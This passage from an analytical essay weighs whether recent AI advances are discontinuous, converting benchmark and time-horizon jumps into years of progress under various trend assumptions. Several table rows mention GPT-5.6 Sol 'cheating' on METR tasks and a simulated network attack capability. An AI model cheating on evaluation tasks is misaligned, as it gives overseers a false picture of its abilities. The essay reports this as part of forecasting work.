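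The size of this gap is, by itself, weak evidence about continuity. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 2.8 doublings a year benchmarks would be less than two years ahead of real work. Some of the gap also arises because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which would account for more than three of the five doublings.

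His stronger finding is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, so the gap is widening. If so, the benchmarks overstate how fast the horizon is growing as well as how long it is. But four months is a short period, and employees may choose to hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length.

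Naam and Zvi may both be right about what they measure. Progress on checkable tasks could have doubled at Anthropic while ordinary work improved slowly, and METR's November results on judgement suggest this is at least possible. Forecasts of self-improving AI depend most on how much of the remaining research is ordinary work.

### Sizes in years

The size-in-years formula puts these advances on one scale. On Epoch's index, the best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15 months later, or about 3 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 after another 12 weeks. At the earlier rate, the 6.6-point gain would have taken 2.2 years, so the discontinuity is 2.0 years. But that rate is uncertain, because GPT-4's score could be off by about five points in either direction. At the 8 points a year that Epoch found over a longer period, the discontinuity is only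 0.6 years. Astra scored 4.5 points more than Fable 5. That gain would have taken 0.30 years at the rate since o1-mini and took 0.24 years, so the discontinuity is about 0.06 years.

The earlier ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) gives a best score of about 0.5 per cent, and its *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gives 30.2 per cent. For the horizons, the table uses METR's fitted doubling times and compares both later models with the model that preceded them on METR's chart below the 16-hour limit.

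| Advance | Earlier trend | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini on Epoch's index | 3 points a year | 2.0 |
| o1-mini on Epoch's index | 8 points a year | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index | 14.9 points a year | 0.07 |
| Opus 4.6's time horizon | Doubling every 196 days | 0.4 |
| Opus 4.6's time horizon | Doubling every 89 days | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, cheating counted as failure | Doubling every 131 days | No new record |
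| GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, cheating discarded | Doubling every 131 days | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, cheating counted as success | Doubling every 131 days | Over 1.2 |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Linear | 0.25 |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Linear | 0.7 |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, either harness | Exponential | Slightly below zero |
| Anthropic's index in the year to October 2026 | Rate before October 2025 | 0.9 |
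| First complete simulated network attack | Always zero | Undefined |

None of these jumps comes near the ten years that AI Impacts required. The size of the jump on the simulated attack can't be calculated, because the earlier record was zero. The figures for ARC-AGI-3 deserve little weight, because two points make a poor trend and a score capped at 100 per cent can't grow exponentially for long. Even so, the "step change" amounts to a few months of progress at the very fast pace of the months before.

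A model would have to gain 140 points at once to be ten years early on Epoch's index. The total gain from the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA (February 2023) to GPT-6 Astra is 71 points. With time horizons doubling every 131 days, a ten-year jump from Opus 4.6 would produce a horizon of about 350,000 years. A test that only such a model could fail can't be used to judge whether AI progress is safe to call gradual.

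A threshold of one year would be more informative. Only two rows of the table pass it, each under just one way of treating the data. The changes with the most evidence are changes in slope. Epoch's index bent in 2024 and, less certainly, progress at Anthropic sped up. Neither change has much effect on the formula's result. If Anthropic kept improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, it would take 11 years to get ten years ahead of its old trend.
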